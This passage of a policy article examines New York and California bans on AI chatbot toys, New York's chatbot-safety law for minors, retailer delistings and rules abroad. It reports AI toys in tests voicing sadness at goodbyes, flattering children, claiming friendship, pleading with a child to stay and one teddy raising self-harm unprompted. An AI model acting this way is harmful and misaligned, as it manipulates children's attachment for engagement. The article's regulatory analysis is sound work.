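New York came closer to requiring a study. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows that the first version of the state's bill contained a section called "Interagency study" and that the next version dropped it. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026), the study would have assessed, within four years, the toys' educational value, their risks to child development and how well parental controls work. The sponsor's announcement that the bill had passed the Senate,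 New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, still promised that a task force of four state bodies would study the risks during the pause, but the text that Hochul signed does not mention a task force.

The state could still set up a study, and universities could run one without a legal requirement. But as the laws stand, the bans will end in 2031 and 2032 whether or not anyone has learned anything by then, and the toys can go back on sale.

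### New York's rules on what a chatbot may say

On 28 October, four weeks before the toy ban, Hochul signed a law that prohibits a list of "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to people under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers passed it in June, unanimously in the Assembly, despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calling it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

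The Senate's version of the bill has the same title as the toy ban, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, by voice or in writing, whether or not the system has the three traits that make a toy an AI companion. A toy that avoids the ban by having no memory would still have to follow these rules. So would a Gabbo given to a child in New York this Christmas, because the law applies to the service behind the toy as well as to new sales. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order them to destroy data.

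Toys have shown several of the twelve prohibited features in tests. A chatbot may not suggest that it experiences human emotions, make emotional appeals, flatter the child, or state or imply that it has a personal relationship with the child. Miko 3's expression of sadness at a goodbye would break at least two of these rules. So would a toy that agreed it was a child's best friend and said how much it looked forward to their chats.

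Other rules would prohibit things that look harmless or even useful. A chatbot may not use personal information that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Hannah's rabbit would probably break this rule if it asked her the next morning, "Did you build your tower again?" The rule would also make it hard to build a reading tutor that remembered a child's worries about school.

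The rule against claiming to be alive extends to fictional characters. Read literally, it would stop a toy from playing a pirate. It would also stop a toy from yawning when a child tucks it into bed, which would have been the kind response to the three-year-old in London. Gabbo's reply to that child, that it never gets tired, would comply with the rule.

The law creates a similar problem when a child is upset. It prohibits unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a child says "I'm sad", the toy can answer. But a robot that hears crying and asks what is wrong does so unprompted, and the bill makes no exception for checking on a child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". The attorney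 general can write regulations, and a sensible one would allow pretend play that the child has started and a question when a child seems upset.

Even with these faults, the October law deals with emotional manipulation more directly than either toy ban. It also has no end date, so it would apply to any toys that return to New York's shops in 2032. New York already required companies to tell users of AI companions, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out. This older rule is less likely to help, since the children who met Kismet knew it was a machine and still thought it was shy.

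### Shops acted before the laws did

Neither ban affects toys on sale this Christmas. On 23 November a coalition of more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed the toys were safe, including for children's psychological development. It also asked them to warn and refund earlier buyers. The coalition argued that such products "should be shown to be safe before they reach children" (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*), and pointed out that a company can change the AI inside a toy at any time.

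Amazon acted within ten days, confirming on 2 December that it was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved and would now require approval in advance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, a brand must offer an experience suitable for children, obey privacy law, get parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control the child's activity and data. According to the advocacy group Fairplay, the removed toys included those of Miko, Curio, FoloToy's rival Alilo and five other brands, though it told Giella that a few others had not been removed. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will also not sell the toys in California once the ban there begins.

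Amazon's conditions fall well short of what the coalition asked for. They don't require an independent test, and they don't cover attachment or what a toy does when a child says goodbye. Amazon also hasn't explained how it will judge whether an experience is suitable. Because it approves brands rather than individual toys, a maker might get approval with one toy and then sell another, or update the first.

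eBay went further. On 4 December it prohibited the sale anywhere in the world of toys for children that connect to a companion chatbot, according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. Amazon's removals apply only in the United States and Canada. Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, welcomed eBay's decision on Fairplay's behalf and offered to help carry it out.

Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, reports that Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling new AI toys. Walmart described a narrower policy to Giella, saying that it blocks AI or internet-connected toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements. This implies that it could still sell certified toys.

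These decisions matter more to a parent in Ohio than either state's law. Companies made them quickly because no legislature had to pass them, and can reverse them just as quickly. Toymakers can still sell from their own websites, and stopping those sales will depend on the bans.

### Privacy law and other countries

Before 2026, the main American protection for children who talk to toys was a privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information, which includes recordings of the child's voice. Parents can see the data and have it deleted. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, revised its rules in 2025. Companies now need separate consent to share a child's data with outsiders unless the service depends on sharing it. The rabbit's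 maker would not need separate consent to send Hannah's words to an AI company to produce a reply, but it would need that consent to let the company train a model on them.

COPPA regulates the data a company collects and keeps, and has almost nothing to do with what a toy says. Once a parent has agreed to the data collection, a toy can beg a child to stay without violating the law. Miko told Giella that its robot has a COPPA certification, which the robot could hold while saying everything PIRG's testers heard it say about being sad.

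Other states and Congress have been slower. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a federal bill and a Maryland bill that died, and Giella reports a Pennsylvania proposal for a three-year moratorium. ABC News reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

The European Union has no ban on AI toys. Its new toy safety regulation requires makers of connected toys to assess risks to children's mental health, Constantin reports, but it will not apply until August 2030. The AI Act already prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities, if this distorts a person's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This seems to fit a toy that pleads with a four-year-old, but a regulator would need to show that significant harm was likely, and there is no study of children to rely on. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools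 is easier to apply because it requires no proof of harm.

Britain's toy safety rules date from 2011 and focus on physical dangers such as choking, fire and chemicals. The government has consulted on toy safety and the duties of online marketplaces, and the House of Lords discussed AI toys in October, according to Verghese. A law passed in 2025 lets ministers update product rules without a new act of Parliament, but J. Paul Wright of the British group Alliance 4 Children complained to Giella that ministers have not used their powers. Constantin reports that the BBC found an AI teddy on sale in Britain for three-year-olds had brought up self-harm unprompted.

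Zhu reported that in 2025 China's industry ministry planned to promote AI toys, many of which are made in the country, and to tighten their safety standards. In December of that year, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave. The rule on leaving addresses the problem of goodbyes without banning role-play.

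### Is a ban the right response?

Children Now argues that existing safety rules are out of date and that children should not be used to test whether a new product is safe. The argument is strong because children are already using these toys, and nobody is recording the results or comparing them with a control group. Parents also can't judge the risk by trying out a toy for a few minutes.

Some of the evidence behind the bans is less relevant. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and argues that companies are now putting the same technology into toys. His death is a good reason to regulate chatbots, but he was not talking to a toy, so SB 867 would not have protected him. A teenager's romance with an invented character is also a poor guide to how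 a four-year-old relates to a plush rocket toy.

The Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, shares the aim of protecting minors but calls the bill too broad in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It warns that the bill would deny children beneficial technology and discourage investment. Retailers and a business group that campaigns against lawsuits also opposed the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)*. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade body, opposes moratoria in general, supports a study instead and is writing its own safety guidelines, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

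The lost benefits from banning the toys now on sale are probably small. Nobody has shown that a child learned anything from Gabbo or Kumma, and a child who can't have one still has books, a tablet and other children. The loss is greater for the toys that companies might build by 2030. An LLM robot that understood a child with a speech difficulty could help that child a great deal, and a company is less likely to develop one if it can't sell it in two of the country's largest states.

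A ban could also push children towards something worse. Neither law stops a six-year-old from using a parent's phone to talk to a general chatbot with no limits on its subjects. It is hard to know how often that would happen. A phone is a poor replacement for something to cuddle, and many families would buy an ordinary teddy bear instead.

The main alternative to a ban is to regulate the toys' design or test them before sale, as Goodacre and Gibson recommend. California has adopted a version of this for chatbots in general. ABC News reports that in the same month as the toy ban, Newsom signed a law that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit.

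The better approach depends on the harm. A ban goes further than necessary if the concern is that a toy will discuss sex, tell a child where to find matches or object when the child says goodbye. A laboratory could test for all of these in a few weeks and repeat the tests after every update, and Kumma's improvement suggests that makers could pass. But a few weeks of testing cannot show whether a year with a talking rabbit makes a four-year-old less interested in other children. Because a toy could pass every test now available and still do this kind of harm, it is reasonable to keep such toys off the market while researchers study the question.

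That defence of the bans works only if someone does the research. The states could improve both laws by exempting studies approved by an ethics board, and they could pay for one large trial. The trial would need about 155 families with a talking toy and 155 with the same toy switched to silent to detect a difference of 0.32 standard deviations in social skills, the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The toys would cost about $31,000 at Gabbo's price of $99, and staff to visit and test the 310 children would cost far more. A year-long trial would finish well before either ban expires.
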